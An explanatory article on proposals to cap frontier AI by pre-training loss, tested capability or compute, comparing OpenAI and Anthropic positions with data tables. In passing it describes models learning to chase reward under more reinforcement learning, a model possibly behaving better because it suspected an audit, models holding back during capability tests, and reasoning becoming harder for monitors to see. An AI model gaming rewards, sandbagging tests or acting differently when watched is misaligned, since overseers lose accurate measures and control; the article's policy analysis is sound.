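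Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that most of what developers do after pre-training is make use of it. According to 机器之心, the case for measuring perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, is that one number covers a wide range of abilities, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It could therefore give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. It also addresses the weakness of compute limits, because an algorithm that trains a better predictor with less compute lowers perplexity just as a bigger run would. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR calling perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

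Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently and each currently tests on its own data. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the tokenization problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

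Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison Kaplan drew from OpenAI's data. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

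| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss also failed to track capability across three successive Claude Sonnet models, whose scores rose from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed at about 0.279. Together, these cases are strong evidence against relying on loss alone.

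Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could deliberately raise its loss with almost no downside. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, or train partly toward a goal other than predicting the next token. The model might still be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A zero-knowledge proof of a model's score, like the one Liang and colleagues designed, can show that the weights really produce a loss of 0.90, but not that the developer tried to get a lower one. A checked transcript would help more, since reviewers could look for such changes in the training code.

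The third objection is that developers under a cap on pre-training would take smaller models and apply much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A flaw in how the training rewards answers can teach a model to pursue a high score, and more training strengthens that habit. 机器之心 reports misbehavior scores, where lower is better, from Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through later training at the same time. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be undergoing a test, so it may have behaved better because of the audit.

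OpenAI has the opposite worry. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has published enough to show which danger is greater.

### Limiting what a model can do

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements of the finished model, including a general capability score, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test models before release. A developer can understate a general capability score only by selling a worse product or lying, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

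Such a rule is the most direct, since most agreements are ultimately about capability, but it also requires the most from the tests. Scher and Thiergart write that a verifier would have to ensure that it is testing the right model, that neither side can steal from the other during the tests, and that the tests work. Hashes of the weights can confirm that the model is the right one, and protected processors or a secure site could help prevent theft. Ensuring that the tests work is hardest. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failure may mean only that the testers prompted the model badly or that it held back. Scher doubts that anyone can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do.

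Benchmark scores also lack a natural unit. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually rank models, but that one more point might represent a huge advance or almost nothing. A ranking is enough for a rule that no new model may outperform a named existing one, but a rule that capability may rise by five points a year works only if a point always represents the same gain in capability.

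Another drawback of testing the finished model is that the weights already exist by then, and a state could copy them. Developers can measure loss during training.

### One efficient model under each rule

Suppose last year's best model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a developer now matches it with 4 × 10^24. An agreement that came into force a year ago with a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow the new run. The table shows whether the run would be detected under other rules, first on a monitored cluster and then on 1,000 hidden chips, which could finish it in 116 days.

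| Rule | Monitored cluster | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Limit that halves every 8 months | Yes, because it has fallen to 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Limit that halves every 12 months | No, because it is still 5 × 10^24 | No |
| Filter at 10^25 FLOP | No | No |
| Filter at 10^24 FLOP | Yes, and tests of the model follow | No |
| Rules on methods, data and parent models | Yes, if the saving came from something not permitted | No |
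| Research restrictions | Perhaps, when the new method appears in the training code | Perhaps, through an informant or intelligence |
| Limit on perplexity | Yes, if the saving came from better pre-training; no, if it came from reinforcement learning | No |
| Limit on tested capability | Yes, if the tests bring out what the model can do | No, unless inspectors obtain the model |

The limits on perplexity and capability are assumed to be set just below last year's best model. The faster schedule works only because last year's model exceeded the original compute limit by a factor of four. If the compute needed fell tenfold again, the next version would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below both the limit at that point, 1.25 × 10^24, and the filter at 10^24. A hundred hidden chips could train it in the same 116 days.
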